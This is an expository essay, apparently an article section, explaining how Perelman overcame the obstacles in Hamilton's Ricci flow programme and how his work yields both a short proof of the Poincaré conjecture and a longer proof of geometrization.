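The third tool was a theorem that guarantees a limit only if the curvature stays bounded after magnification and the manifold does not become arbitrarily thin. Assuming both conditions, Hamilton found a short list of models for singularities. If the curvature grows at most in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the time left before the singularity, the model looks like a shrinking round sphere or a shrinking cylinder. (For the round 3-sphere, the curvature is exactly 1/(4τ).) He also proved that manifolds with this type of singularity do not become too thin. If the curvature grows faster, the model is a steady soliton, a solution that never changes shape. One kind has positive curvature and contains a neck-like region where surgery is possible. The other is the product of a line and a surface called the cigar.

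### The obstacles that remained in 2000

Hamilton conjectured that a manifold does not become too thin near a singularity of the Ricci flow, a statement he called the Little Loop Lemma, but he could not prove it in general. Bounded curvature does not prevent this thinning, which geometers call collapse. A flat three-dimensional torus can get thinner and thinner in one direction while its curvature stays zero, and its limit is then a two-dimensional surface rather than a 3-manifold. Even the simply connected 3-sphere can collapse, because circles fill it in a regular way and we can shrink them all towards points while the curvature stays bounded.

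To prove it, he would have needed to control a quantity that remains informative under any magnification. Tao explains in *Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture* that the quantities known at the time either became uninformative near a singularity or did not control the whole geometry. Volume is a simple example of the first problem. If we magnify lengths by 1,000, a bound of 1 on the volume of a manifold becomes a bound of a billion, and in the limit the bound gives no information.

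The cigar was the other obstacle. It is an infinite plane with coordinates x and y and the metric

ds² = (dx² + dy²)/(1 + x² + y²).

The cigar has a rounded tip at its centre. A circle of coordinate radius ρ has circumference 2πρ/√(1 + ρ²), which approaches 2π as ρ grows, so far from the centre the surface is a tube of nearly constant width. As the cigar evolves, points slide along it towards the tip, but its shape never changes. The product of the cigar and a line is a three-dimensional model with no spherical neck. Far from the tip, the cigar's cross-section is a circle rather than a sphere, so there is nowhere to make the cut that surgery requires. Cipra, in *First of Seven Millennium Problems Nears Completion*, adds that because the cigar remains stationary, it never forms a narrow tendril to break off.

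Hamilton suspected that this model never occurs on a closed 3-manifold, but could not exclude it. The two obstacles were closely related. When L is large, a region of size L in the product of the cigar and a line has volume roughly proportional to L², compared with L³ in ordinary space. The product therefore looks thinner at larger scales, which is a form of collapse. A strong enough theorem against collapse would also exclude the cigar, and Perelman proved one in 2002.

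Even with a complete list of models, surgery could have failed. Each surgery alters the metric slightly, and Cao and Zhu explain that the errors might build up and bring the surgeries so close together that infinitely many would occur in a finite time. The flow could not then be continued past that time.

All these difficulties remain even if every loop in the manifold can shrink to a point, so Hamilton could not have avoided them by working on Poincaré's conjecture alone. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's history of the problem, progress on both conjectures had stalled by 2000, and nobody could tell whether Poincaré's was true or which method might decide it.

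## 2002 and 2003: how Perelman controlled the flow

In November 2002 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman, of the Steklov Institute in St Petersburg, posted online *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications* (Perelman 2002), which removed both obstacles that had stopped Hamilton. He proved that a closed manifold cannot become arbitrarily thin as it approaches a singularity, which also excluded the cigar. Four months later, in *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds* (Perelman 2003), he showed how to perform surgery on any closed 3-manifold and continue the flow for as long as any of the manifold remains.

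The proofs of Poincaré's conjecture and geometrization both start from these results and then diverge. In the introduction to the 2002 paper, Perelman names geometrization as the goal and does not mention Poincaré's conjecture. He never assumes in the shared part of the proofs that loops can shrink to a point.

### A quantity that never decreases

Hamilton had lacked a quantity that stayed informative under magnification. Perelman found one by combining the metric with an extra function, f. In dimension three his formula is

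W(g, f, τ) = ∫ [τ(R + |∇f|²) + f − 3] u dV, where u = (4πτ)^(−3/2) e^(−f).

- g is the metric, and the integral over dV adds up contributions from the whole manifold by volume.
- R is the scalar curvature, the sum of the Ricci curvatures in three perpendicular directions. On a round 3-sphere of radius r, it is 6/r².
- f is a smooth function on the manifold, and |∇f| is its slope.
- τ is a positive number that sets the scale. W is most sensitive to regions of size about √τ.
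- u is a density that depends on f and τ. We allow only those f for which u adds up to 1 over the manifold, so we can picture u as one gram of ink spread through the space. The ink is dense where f is low.

In ordinary flat space, if the ink has spread from a single point for a time τ, then u is a bell curve and W is zero.

To use W, we let g, τ and the ink all change together. The metric follows the Ricci flow. The number τ falls by 1 per unit of time, so it measures the time left until some chosen moment. The ink follows a heat equation that runs backwards, ∂u/∂t = −Δu + Ru, which means that we choose how the ink lies at the end and let it spread as we go back towards the start. The term Ru compensates for the changing volume of the manifold, so the total stays at 1. With these choices, a calculation that Perelman calls routine gives

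dW/dt = 2τ ∫ |Ric + ∇²f − g/(2τ)|² u dV,

where ∇²f stands for the second derivatives of f. The right-hand side is an integral of squares multiplied by a positive density, so W never decreases.

W stays constant only if Ric + ∇²f = g/(2τ) everywhere, which happens only when the manifold shrinks without changing shape. A round 3-sphere with time τ left has squared radius 4τ, so its Ricci curvature is exactly g/(2τ) and we can take f constant. Then τR is 1.5, the condition on the ink makes f about 1.27, and W is about 1.5 + 1.27 − 3 = −0.23. W keeps this value until the sphere vanishes, even though the curvature goes to infinity.

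Perelman arrived at W while trying to prove that the flow cannot return to an earlier shape, at the same or a different size. He began with a simpler formula, the integral of (R + |∇f|²)e^(−f), which physicists already used in string theory. This ruled out shapes that return at the same size or larger, except those that never change shape. To deal with shapes that return smaller, he inserted τ. The word "entropy" in his title comes from statistical physics. If we treat τ as a temperature, −W has the form of an entropy, and both τ and −W fall as the flow runs.

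The formula does not depend on loops, and it works on a closed manifold of any dimension n if we replace 3 by n. Perelman points out that the first ten of his thirteen sections need no restriction on dimension or curvature.

### What the earlier quantities lacked

To explain why W was such an advance, Tao calls a quantity *critical* if magnifying the manifold does not change it, and *coercive* if a bound on it restricts the whole geometry. Studying a singularity requires a quantity that has both properties and that the flow keeps under control.

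Total volume is not critical, because a bound on it becomes useless under magnification. The minimum of the scalar curvature R never decreases under the flow, and magnification makes a lower bound on it more useful. If R is at least −6 everywhere, multiplying lengths by 1,000 makes it at least −0.000006. But a lower bound still allows the curvature to be enormous and positive, or the manifold to be very thin, so this minimum is not coercive. According to Tao, the other estimates that Hamilton obtained by following the points where a quantity is largest or smallest also controlled curvature from below but not from above, except under special assumptions such as positive curvature.

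W is critical, since it stays the same if we multiply lengths by 1,000 and τ by a million. It is also coercive in the way Hamilton's programme needed, because it is very negative if any part of the manifold is very thin. Tao writes that experts soon realised that several steps that had looked impossible were now feasible. In 2006 he explained that mathematicians considered the regularity problem for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow extremely difficult because they knew of no quantity for it that was both critical and coercive.

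### Non-collapsing

A ball of radius r in ordinary space has volume of about 4.19r³. Perelman measured thinness by comparing the volume of a ball with r³. For a positive number κ, a metric is κ-non-collapsed on the scale ρ if

Vol(B) ≥ κr³

for every ball B of radius r < ρ in which no curvature is larger than 1/r² in absolute value. The condition on curvature leaves out balls whose volume is small for a harmless reason, such as a ball that wraps all the way around a tiny round sphere.

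*Perelman's non-collapsing theorem: if the Ricci flow on a closed manifold runs smoothly up to a finite time T, there is a κ > 0 such that the metric is κ-non-collapsed on the scale √T at every moment before T.*

The proof is short once we have W.

1. Suppose that at time t some ball of radius r meets the condition on curvature but has a volume V that is tiny compared with r³. Spread the ink almost evenly over this ball and set τ = r².
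2. The density of the ink is about 1/V, so f is about ln(V/r³) minus a constant. The other terms in W stay bounded because the curvature is at most 1/r² and the ink can thin out gradually near the edge. W is therefore at most ln(V/r³) + C, where C is a fixed number. If the volume were 1,000 times smaller, this bound would be lower by about 6.9.
3. Run the ink back to time 0, where τ is t + r². Since W never decreases as time goes forward, it was at least as negative at the start.
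4. The starting metric is one fixed metric on a closed manifold, so W cannot be less than some number −A there, however we spread the ink, for any τ in the range we need. It follows that ln(V/r³) + C ≥ −A, or V ≥ e^(−A−C) r³, and we can take κ = e^(−A−C).

The value of κ depends on the starting metric and on T. A manifold that starts thin may stay thin, but it cannot get thinner without limit before time T. Hamilton had hoped to prove this with his Little Loop Lemma, and Perelman described it as removing "the major stumbling block in Hamilton's approach to geometrization".

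We can now exclude the product of the cigar and a line. In the metric given in the previous section, the curvature at distance s from the tip is 2/cosh² s. If a ball of radius L in the product has its centre at distance 2L from the tip of the cigar, every point of the ball is at least L from the tip. For L ≥ 1, the curvature in the ball is therefore below 1/L², so the ball meets the condition. Its volume is less than 2π²L² because the circles around the cigar are never longer than 2π. The ratio of volume to L³ is then below 20/L, which approaches zero as L grows, so no positive κ works for every L.

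A model of a singularity must be κ-non-collapsed on every scale L, with the same κ. If a metric is κ-non-collapsed on the scale 1 and we multiply lengths by a million, it is κ-non-collapsed on the scale of a million with the same κ, because V and r³ grow by the same factor. In the limit there is no upper bound on the scale, which rules out the cigar times a line. Perelman proved more generally that if a model is the product of a line and an oriented surface, the surface is a round sphere. The model is then a cylinder, which can be cut along a spherical cross-section.

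Perelman also found a second critical quantity, the reduced volume, that works better for studying only part of a manifold. It depends on paths that start at a chosen point and go back in time. The 𝓛-length of a path is the integral of √τ(R + |speed|²), where τ is now the time elapsed going backwards, so it is large if the path moves fast or stays where R is large. If l is the smallest 𝓛-length of any path to a given point, divided by 2√τ, then the reduced volume is the integral of τ^(−3/2)e^(−l) over the manifold. It never increases as we go back in time. If the chosen point is in a very thin ball, the reduced volume is soon close to zero, so it would also have to be close to zero at the start of the flow, which is impossible for a fixed starting metric. Tao notes that W is not strictly necessary for Poincaré's conjecture, since the reduced volume is enough. This simplification does not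 depend on simple connectedness, because the reduced volume never increases whatever the fundamental group.

### What a region of high curvature looks like

Non-collapsing ensures that Hamilton's method of magnifying a singularity gives a limit if we follow points where the curvature is close to the highest reached so far. The limit is a flow that has existed for all past time, is not flat, has zero or positive curvature everywhere, and is κ-non-collapsed on every scale. Perelman calls such a flow an ancient κ-solution.

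He classified these models by looking at them in the distant past and shrinking them to a standard size. The rescaled model approaches a shape that the flow shrinks without otherwise changing. In dimension three, this shape can only be a round sphere or a quotient of one, a round cylinder, or the quotient of a cylinder by a symmetry that reverses its length. If the shape is a round sphere or a quotient of one, the model has always been perfectly round. If it is a cylinder, the model may be the cylinder itself, an infinite tube with one rounded end, or a closed, sausage-shaped sphere. Perelman overlooked the sausage in 2002 but corrected this in the second paper, where he constructed an example by starting the flow from longer and longer cylinders with a cap at each end.

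From this classification, he deduced that every point of a model has one of the following around it:

- a *neck*, which is nearly a round cylinder of finite length;
- a *cap*, which is a ball, or a projective space with a ball removed, that ends in a neck;
- a closed manifold of positive curvature, which is a 3-sphere, a projective space or another quotient of the round 3-sphere.

(Projective space here means the 3-sphere with each point glued to the one opposite.)

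Surgery requires the same description at every point of high curvature in the actual manifold, including points where the curvature is far below the maximum. Perelman proved by contradiction that there is a length r such that every point with R ≥ 1/r² has a neck, a cap or a closed positively curved piece around it.

1. Suppose no such r exists. Then there are flows with points of higher and higher curvature Q whose surroundings match none of the models. Choose each point so that every point with curvature above 2Q, throughout a long stretch of the recent past, does match a model.
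2. Magnify so that the curvature at the chosen point becomes 1. To get a limit, we need to know that the curvature stays bounded within any fixed distance of this point.
3. If it did not, some path would reach infinite curvature after a finite distance. The points near the end of this path match models, so they lie in thinner and thinner necks, and close to the end the space looks like a curved cone. Hamilton had shown that a flow with zero or positive curvature cannot produce such a cone.
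4. The limit therefore exists, and related arguments extend it back through all past time. It is then one of the models, which contradicts the choice of the points.

This part of the proof depends on dimension three, the only dimension in which we know that negative curvature disappears under magnification. The classification also relies on knowing every possible two-dimensional cross-section. Simple connectedness is not needed. Assuming it would remove the projective spaces and the other quotients from the list, since they contain loops that cannot shrink to a point, but the necks, balls and spheres would remain and the argument would still require all four steps.

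### One surgery in order

Suppose the flow becomes singular at time T, and let Ω be the part of the manifold where the curvature stays bounded up to T. At time T, Ω still has a smooth metric. The most highly curved parts of Ω consist of necks joined end to end, sometimes closed off by a cap. A *horn* is a chain of necks that gets thinner without end in one direction. Some horns begin in regions of moderate curvature. A component of Ω may also consist entirely of two horns joined at their wide ends, or of one horn with a cap.

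Perelman's procedure uses a small number δ and three lengths, r, ρ and h. The list of necks, caps and closed pieces applies at scales below r. The length ρ is δr, and h, the radius at which he cuts, is less than δρ. If δ is 1/100, then ρ is r/100 and h is less than r/10,000. He proved that, for small enough h, a horn coming from the moderately curved part is a cylinder to within an error of δ where it has narrowed to radius h.

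1. Run the flow until it becomes singular, and find Ω.
2. If R is greater than 1/ρ² everywhere on Ω, stop. Just before this time, necks, caps or a closed positively curved piece covered the whole manifold, so we know what the manifold was.
3. Throw away any component of Ω on which R is greater than 1/ρ² everywhere.
4. In each horn on the components that remain, find a neck of radius h, cut it along its middle sphere and discard the thin end.
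5. Glue a rounded cap onto the cut. An exact hemisphere would not join smoothly enough, so Perelman used a cap very close to one. He also adjusted the metric near the cut to preserve the estimate that limits negative curvature.
6. Remove any component that is already nearly round. The flow would soon shrink it to a point, and we know which manifold it is.
7. Restart the flow on each remaining component.

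*Perelman's collapsing theorem for 3-manifolds* (2009) explains that we know exactly how the topology changes because Perelman cuts only along spheres. To recover the manifold as it was before the cuts at time T, we take the connected sum of the pieces that continue under the flow, the removed pieces, whose topology we know, and finitely many copies of projective space and of the product of a sphere and a circle. Neither of these extra spaces can occur if the manifold is simply connected, so the changes are easier to track, though the cuts are the same.

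According to Khan, Hamilton invented surgery in 1993 but could not use it for the singularities that occur in dimension three. Perelman also reported that he had found an unjustified statement in Hamilton's published argument for dimension four and could not fix it. Perelman's version keeps r, the scale on which he understood the geometry, separate from h, the size of the cuts. He could therefore make the cuts as small and as accurate as he liked without changing r.

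### Why surgeries cannot pile up

Each surgery removes a volume of at least h³, and the flow cannot replace it quickly enough for surgeries to go on without limit in a finite time. Under the Ricci flow, volume changes at the rate −∫R dV, so it grows only where R is negative. Enlarge the starting metric, if necessary, so that R is at least −6 everywhere. The minimum of R then rises at least as fast as the solution of a simple equation, dR/dt = ⅔R², and this gives

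V(t) ≤ V(0)(1 + 4t)^(3/2).

The volume at time 2, for example, is at most 27 times the starting volume. If h is the smallest cutting radius used before time T, the number of surgeries before T is at most V(0)(1 + 4T)^(3/2)/h³. For a starting volume of 100 and a smallest radius of 0.001, this allows up to 2.7 trillion surgeries by time 2, but the proof only requires the number to be finite.

The difficulty is showing that h has a smallest value, because h depends on r, and r depends on a description of high-curvature regions that Perelman had proved only for smooth flows. If r had to shrink after every surgery, h would shrink with it and might have no smallest value.

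Perelman dealt with this by dividing time into intervals, each twice as long as the one before. He showed that if the description holds up to the end of one interval, it also holds through the next with a smaller r. For each new interval he fixed κ first, then r, then δ. This order avoids a circular argument, because the same κ works for every r as long as δ is small enough.

To find κ, Perelman used the reduced volume, which now has to allow for the parts of the manifold that surgery removed or replaced. A path going back in time cannot continue through a cap, because the cap did not exist before the surgery. The proof works if the paths with the least L-length, which counts both curvature and speed, stay away from caps, and Perelman arranged this by making δ small. A new cap has a curvature of about 1/h², so a path that stays near it for long has a large L-length because of the curvature,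 and a path that gets away quickly has a large L-length because of its speed.

To find r, Perelman supposed that the description fails at some time and magnified the point where it first does. If no surgery took place nearby in the recent past, the limit is an ancient κ-solution, so the point has a neck, a cap or a closed piece around it. If there was a surgery nearby, the point is close to a recently added cap. The region around such a cap closely follows the *standard solution*, a particular flow that starts from a half-infinite cylinder with a rounded end. Perelman had already checked that this flow also consists of necks and caps. The description therefore holds at the point in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it fails there.

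Over time r and δ may decrease, but on any finite interval they stay above some positive number, and so does h. The conclusion is the theorem from which both proofs continue:

*From any metric on a closed orientable 3-manifold, we can run a Ricci flow with surgery for all time, with finitely many surgeries in any finite period, unless the whole manifold disappears first.*

Infinitely many surgeries might still occur over infinite time. In 2002, Perelman had claimed that the surgeries eventually stop, based on an estimate for the volume of horns. In his second paper, he withdrew the estimate as unjustified and showed that his other conclusions did not need it.

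### How little the core uses simple connectedness

Tao writes that one can prove the Poincaré conjecture by working only with simply connected manifolds throughout, but that this simplifies just one small point in the argument, the proof that the flow ends in finite time. He credits John Morgan with clarifying this. He is comparing the proof with that of a somewhat wider theorem, about manifolds whose fundamental groups are free products of finite groups and copies of the integers, not with the proof of full geometrization. Perelman's own statements are better evidence for the steps described above because they apply to every closed orientable 3-manifold.

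Tao notes that *Ricci Flow and the Poincare Conjecture*, by John Morgan and Gang Tian, covers only what Poincaré's conjecture requires. Morgan and Tian could leave out the long-time analysis that geometrization needs, but they still had to include the core material on the reduced volume, non-collapsing and flows with surgery. Tao refers readers to their book for all three, as well as for the extinction argument.

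Simple connectedness is a strong hypothesis, but it gives little help here because it is a fact about the whole manifold, while singularities form in small regions. The dumbbell is a 3-sphere, and its neck pinches even though every loop can shrink. We cannot work out from the loops how thin the neck is or how fast it is closing.

Anyone who could control the curvature under Ricci flow on all simply connected closed manifolds could also control it on every closed manifold with a finite fundamental group. If the group has n elements, the manifold's universal cover is closed and simply connected, and any metric on the manifold lifts to it. How fast the flow changes a metric at a point depends only on the metric nearby, so the flow on the cover repeats the original flow n times over, with the same curvature at corresponding points. For example, the fundamental group of Poincaré's homology sphere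 has 120 elements, so if a neck pinches there, 120 necks pinch at the same moment on its universal cover. This argument does not extend to closed manifolds with infinite fundamental groups, whose universal covers are not closed, but Perelman's estimates apply to these manifolds too.

A mathematician who wanted to use the Ricci flow to prove only Poincaré's conjecture would thus have met the same obstacles as Hamilton, and would have needed a way past them at least as strong on simply connected manifolds as Perelman's. The narrower goal would have removed a few items from the lists of caps and closed pieces, but the mathematician would still have had to find a critical and coercive quantity, exclude the cigar and keep the surgeries apart. This applies only to the Ricci flow method and does not rule out a completely different proof that relies more on simple connectedness. It also does not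 make Poincaré's conjecture depend on geometrization, since the core of the proof is a theorem about a flow and does not use the eight geometries.

For some manifolds the core is enough to finish the proof. Perelman showed that if R is at least a positive number a everywhere at the start, the whole manifold disappears by time 3/(2a). The manifold must then be a connected sum of quotients of the round 3-sphere and copies of the space of pairs of points mentioned above, and if it is simply connected it is the 3-sphere. More than twenty years earlier, Richard Schoen and Shing-Tung Yau, and Mikhail Gromov and Blaine Lawson, had classified the manifolds that have a metric of positive scalar curvature, except that they could not exclude pieces built from counterexamples to Poincaré's conjecture. A general simply connected manifold may start with negative scalar curvature in places, and then the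 core does not show whether the flow ends or runs forever. Perelman had to use the assumption about loops to settle this.

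## 2003 to 2012: the short proof of Poincaré and the long proof of geometrization

Perelman's work contains two proofs of Poincaré's conjecture, only one of which uses geometrization. Both begin with the Ricci flow with surgery. The short proof shows that the flow on a simply connected manifold ends after a finite time, then identifies the manifold from how it disappeared. The long proof applies to every closed 3-manifold. It follows the flow, for all time if necessary, and finds Thurston's geometric pieces at late times. Poincaré's conjecture then follows by the six steps given earlier. The geometers Bruce Kleiner and John Lott point out in *Notes on Perelman's Papers* that the long proof never uses the theorem that the flow ends on simply connected manifolds.

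The long proof came first, at least in outline. In March 2003, Perelman's second paper classified closed 3-manifolds well enough to settle both the Poincaré and geometrization conjectures, assuming a theorem about thin manifolds that he stated without proof. The short proof followed in July, in Perelman (2003), *Finite extinction time for the solutions to the Ricci flow*. There he called his earlier classification "sufficient to answer topological questions" and presented finite extinction mainly as an interesting question about the flow. He also remarked that it gave a direct proof of the elliptization conjecture, which includes Poincaré's. The short proof of Poincaré's conjecture therefore does not need geometrization, but it uses a method that Perelman developed for the general problem.

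### The width of a manifold

At a dinner in New York on 25 April 2003, Perelman asked the geometer Tobias Colding whether the Ricci flow on the 3-sphere always ends in finite time, whatever metric it starts from. He said one difficulty was that he knew no good general way to construct minimal surfaces, which are surfaces, like soap films, whose area does not change to first order when we move them slightly. Colding and William Minicozzi found a way to construct them in *Estimates for the extinction time for the Ricci flow on certain 3-manifolds*. Perelman posted his own answer to the question shortly before theirs, but their version is easier to picture.

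Take the 3-sphere x² + y² + z² + w² = 1 and slice it at each value of w from −1 to 1. The first slice is a point. The slices then grow into larger and larger spheres, reach an area of 4π at w = 0 and shrink to a point again. A family of spheres that begins and ends at points in this way is a sweepout. Some sweepouts are wasteful, with slices much larger than they need to be, so we judge each one by its largest slice and look for the sweepout whose largest slice is smallest:

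W(g) = minimum over sweepouts of the largest area of any slice.

W is the width of the manifold. If no sweepout attains the minimum, W is the value that the best sweepouts approach. *Width and finite extinction time of Ricci flow* (Colding and Minicozzi, 2007), a later account for non-specialists, loosely describes the width as the area of the smallest sphere needed to "pull over" the manifold.

The minimum is taken only over sweepouts that can be deformed into one another. If one of them could be deformed into a family of single points, the width would be zero and the argument would prove nothing. The assumption about loops prevents this, because by a standard theorem of topology every simply connected closed 3-manifold has a sweepout that cannot be deformed into points. The three-dimensional torus has no such sweepout, which is consistent with the fact that a flat torus never changes under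 the flow. Colding and Minicozzi note that their estimate for the width uses the topology of the manifold only to ensure that the width is positive.

The width depends only on area, and a sphere that crosses itself still has an area, so the slices may cross themselves. This let Colding and Minicozzi avoid the difficulty that had defeated many direct attacks. Another well-known approach to Poincaré's conjecture, which Freedman, Yau and at least six other mathematicians had considered, also used sweepouts to look for a minimal sphere, but it needed an embedded one.

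### Why the width reaches zero

The width equals the total area of one or more minimal spheres. Under the Ricci flow, the area A of a minimal sphere changes at a rate of at most

−4π − ½R_min A,

where R_min is the smallest value of the scalar curvature on the manifold. The 4π comes from the Gauss–Bonnet theorem, by which the total curvature of a sphere is 4π whatever its metric. The other term can make the area grow if R_min is negative. But under the flow R_min rises towards zero, and at time t it is at least −3/(2(t + C)), where C is a positive number that depends on the starting metric. Together these facts give the inequality that Colding and Minicozzi proved:

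dW/dt ≤ −4π + 3W/(4(t + C)).

The first term lowers the width by about 12.6 per unit of time. The second works against it but weakens as t grows. To see which wins, multiply by (t + C)^(−3/4) and integrate from 0 to T:

W(T)/(T + C)^(3/4) ≤ W(0)/C^(3/4) − 16π[(T + C)^(1/4) − C^(1/4)].

Suppose R is at least −1.5 everywhere at the start, so we can take C = 1, and the starting width is 100. At T = 15, the right-hand side is 100 − 50.3 = 49.7. Multiplying by 16^(3/4), which is 8, gives a width of at most 398. At T = 80, the right-hand side is 100 − 100.5 = −0.5, and multiplying by 27 gives a width of at most −14. The width is an area and can't be negative, so the flow must have ended before time 80.

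The width may grow at first, as the bound of 398 allows, and a wider manifold may last longer, but none can last forever. This is because the fraction in the inequality is ¾, which makes the quantity we subtract grow without limit, like the fourth root of T. If the fraction were greater than 1, that quantity would stay bounded, and the inequality would allow a wide enough manifold to last forever.

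On a round 3-sphere the width is 4πr². Since r² falls by 4 per unit of time, the width falls by 16π, four times the guaranteed 4π. Colding and Minicozzi also showed that minimal spheres of the type that realise the width cannot lose area faster than 16π per unit of time.

Perelman used discs instead of spheres. For each loop in a family of loops that can shrink to a point, he took the smallest disc that spans it, and he defined a quantity like the width from the areas of these discs. He let the loops shorten as the metric evolved, and found the same inequality with 2π in place of 4π, because 2π is the Gauss–Bonnet contribution of a disc. But a loop may run along an arc and then double back over it, and it is unclear how such a loop should shorten. Perelman therefore added a small extra circle to the manifold and made each loop wind once around it as it went, so that it could never double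 back. Steven Altschuler and Matthew Grayson had already developed this device for curves. Colding and Minicozzi used spheres, so they did not need to move any curves.

Surgery could have spoiled either argument by suddenly increasing the areas. Perelman dealt with this by mapping the manifold just before a surgery onto each piece left just after it. These maps stretch distances by a factor as close to 1 as we like, so the areas hardly increase. If the original manifold is simply connected, the image of a family that cannot shrink is also a family that cannot shrink. The inequality therefore applies to every piece, so every piece must disappear.

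### Working backwards to the original manifold

Once the flow has ended, we can recover the manifold by undoing the surgeries in reverse order. Suppose the flow on an unknown simply connected manifold M has a single surgery, which cuts M into two pieces, A and B, and that both pieces later disappear.

1. Just before A disappeared, necks, caps or a closed region of positive curvature covered the whole of it. A was therefore a quotient of the round 3-sphere, the space of pairs of points from a sphere and a circle, or a connected sum of two projective spaces. The same holds for B.
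2. Cutting along a sphere undoes a connected sum, so M is the connected sum of A and B.
3. M is simply connected, so A and B are too. The 3-sphere is the only simply connected manifold on the list in step 1, so A and B are both 3-spheres.
4. A connected sum of two 3-spheres is a 3-sphere, so M is a 3-sphere.

If there is more than one surgery, we start with the last and work back to the first. There are only finitely many, because the flow lasts for a finite time and the surgery times cannot accumulate.

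Steps 1 and 2 do not require M to be simply connected. John Morgan and Gang Tian's *Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture* proves that the flow ends in finite time exactly when the fundamental group is a free product of finite groups and copies of the integers. The backward argument then shows that each of these manifolds is a connected sum of quotients of the 3-sphere and copies of S² × S¹ or its non-orientable version. This covers every manifold with a finite fundamental group, so the short proof goes beyond the Poincaré conjecture and settles both halves of the elliptization conjecture. These manifolds are also exactly the ones that have a metric of positive scalar curvature, which completes the classification that Schoen, Yau, Gromov and Lawson had begun.

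### Thick and thin parts

Many closed manifolds never disappear under Ricci flow, so a proof of geometrization has to describe what they look like after a very long time.

A hyperbolic manifold with curvature −1/r² expands so that r² = r₀² + 4t. Dividing the metric by t lets us compare shapes at different times. If r₀ is 2, then r²/t is 4.4 at time 10 and 4.04 at time 100, and it approaches 4. The rescaled curvature approaches −¼ for any starting size.

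In the product of a hyperbolic two-holed surface and a circle, each point is a pair made of a point on the surface and a point on the circle. The surface expands, but the circle is flat and keeps its length. Dividing the metric by t divides lengths by √t, so at time 10,000 the rescaled circle has one hundredth of its true length. The rescaled manifold keeps getting thinner and looks more and more like a surface.

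In general, one manifold can contain regions of both types. We separate them using a radius ρ, chosen for each point x so that the most negative curvature in the ball of radius ρ around x is exactly −1/ρ². For a fixed small number w, the point is in the thick part if this ball has volume greater than wρ³, and in the thin part otherwise. We can set aside any component on which the scalar curvature is never negative, because it disappears or is flat. Perelman's non-collapsing theorem does not rule out thin parts, because its constant κ may fall towards zero as the flow continues.

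The thick part becomes hyperbolic. In *Completion of the Proof of the Geometrization Conjecture*, Morgan and Tian (2008) outline the argument for this, which Perelman adapted from Hamilton.

1. With a suitable choice of starting scale, R_min at time t is at least −3/(2(t + ¼)). The volume V can therefore grow no faster, in the long run, than t^(3/2), which is the rate for a hyperbolic manifold.
2. The quantity R_min V^(2/3) stays the same under magnification. It never decreases under the flow and never becomes positive, so it approaches a limit.
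3. Its rate of increase depends on how far R exceeds R_min on average. If a thick region survives, R must approach the same value, −3/(2t), at every point of it.
4. The scalar curvature obeys the equation ∂R/∂t = ΔR + ⅔R² + 2|Ric°|², where Ric° measures how much the Ricci curvature differs between directions. If R = −3/(2t) everywhere, the left-hand side is 3/(2t²), ΔR is zero and ⅔R² is also 3/(2t²). Ric° must therefore be zero.

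The Ricci curvature is then the same in every direction, so in dimension three every sectional curvature equals −1/(4t). After rescaling, this becomes the −¼ of the hyperbolic example.

Every complete hyperbolic 3-manifold has a volume above a fixed positive number, so only finitely many hyperbolic pieces can fit into the rescaled manifold. By Mostow's theorem, which also holds for hyperbolic manifolds of finite volume, each piece has only one hyperbolic metric, so it cannot change gradually from one such metric to another. Bamler's *Long-time analysis of 3 dimensional Ricci flow I* (2011) states the result precisely. After some time, finitely many tori separate the thick part from the thin part. From then on, the tori only move continuously, the topology of the thick part stays the same, and no surgery occurs in it.

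Thurston's conjecture requires these tori to be incompressible, and Hamilton had proved this in 1999 for flows without singularities. He tracked the area of the smallest disc that a compressible torus would allow, and showed that it would eventually have to become negative. Perelman got the idea for his extinction proof from this argument, and wrote that he needed no "substantially new ideas" beyond it and the device for moving curves. A simply connected manifold contains no incompressible tori, so someone working only on Poincaré's conjecture would have had little reason to prove Hamilton's theorem. Yet its method supplied the one major step in Perelman's short proof that is not in the long proof.

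### The theorem about thin manifolds

For the thin part, Perelman relied on what geometers now call his collapsing theorem. It concerns graph manifolds, which tori cut into Seifert fibred pieces, the pieces that circles fill in a regular way. For closed manifolds it amounts to this:

*Take a sequence of closed orientable 3-manifolds and a sequence of positive numbers w that approaches zero. Suppose that every point of each manifold is the centre of a ball, of some radius ρ, with curvature at least −1/ρ² and volume at most wρ³, and that the curvature also satisfies certain smoothness bounds. Then all the manifolds far enough along the sequence are graph manifolds.*

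This is because a very thin 3-manifold roughly resembles a space of lower dimension. Where it resembles a surface, a small circle lies over each point of the surface. Where it resembles a line, a small torus or sphere lies over each point of the line. The proof has to fit these local pictures together. Thin parts usually have boundaries, and when they do, the theorem also requires each boundary to be a small incompressible torus. Some condition of this kind on the boundary is necessary. Jianguo Cao and Jian Ge, in *A simple proof of Perelman's collapsing theorem for 3-manifolds* (2010), give the example of a thickened sphere, which can become arbitrarily thin without any negative curvature but is not a graph manifold.

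Topologists already knew that graph manifolds satisfy Thurston's conjecture, so the collapsing theorem completes the proof of geometrization. Perelman stated the theorem but deferred its proof to a separate paper because the proof "has nothing to do with the Ricci flow". That paper never appeared, and several groups supplied proofs instead.

- Takashi Shioya and Takao Yamaguchi published a proof for closed manifolds in 2005. They did not need the smoothness bounds, but they relied on a difficult stability theorem that Perelman had proved in an unpublished manuscript in the early 1990s. Vitali Kapovitch later wrote out a proof of that theorem.
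- In 2007, Laurent Bessières, Gérard Besson, Michel Boileau, Sylvain Maillot and Joan Porti found a different way to complete geometrization, which replaced much of the theory of collapse with Thurston's theorem on Haken manifolds.
- In September 2008, Morgan and Tian posted a proof that included manifolds with boundary and used Perelman's smoothness bounds to avoid the stability theorem.
- Cao and Ge gave a proof in 2009 and a simpler version in 2010.
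- Kleiner and Lott also posted a proof in 2010, *Locally Collapsed 3-Manifolds* (2010), which they intended to be streamlined and self-contained.

The closed case is enough to prove the general theorem if we also use the special case that Thurston settled around 1980, that of Haken manifolds. A prime manifold that contains an incompressible torus is Haken, so Thurston's theorem covers it. If a prime manifold contains no incompressible torus, no torus can separate a thick part from a thin part, so at late times the whole manifold is either hyperbolic or thin.

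### What each proof needs

Kleiner and Lott's reading guide makes it possible to compare the two proofs ingredient by ingredient.

| Ingredient | Short proof of Poincaré | Geometrization |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's basic theory of the flow | Yes | Yes |
| Non-collapsing, by way of the reduced volume | Yes | Yes |
| Description of regions of high curvature | Yes | Yes |
| Surgery that can continue for all time | Yes | Yes |
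| Finite extinction | Yes | No |
| Curvature estimates at late times | No | Yes |
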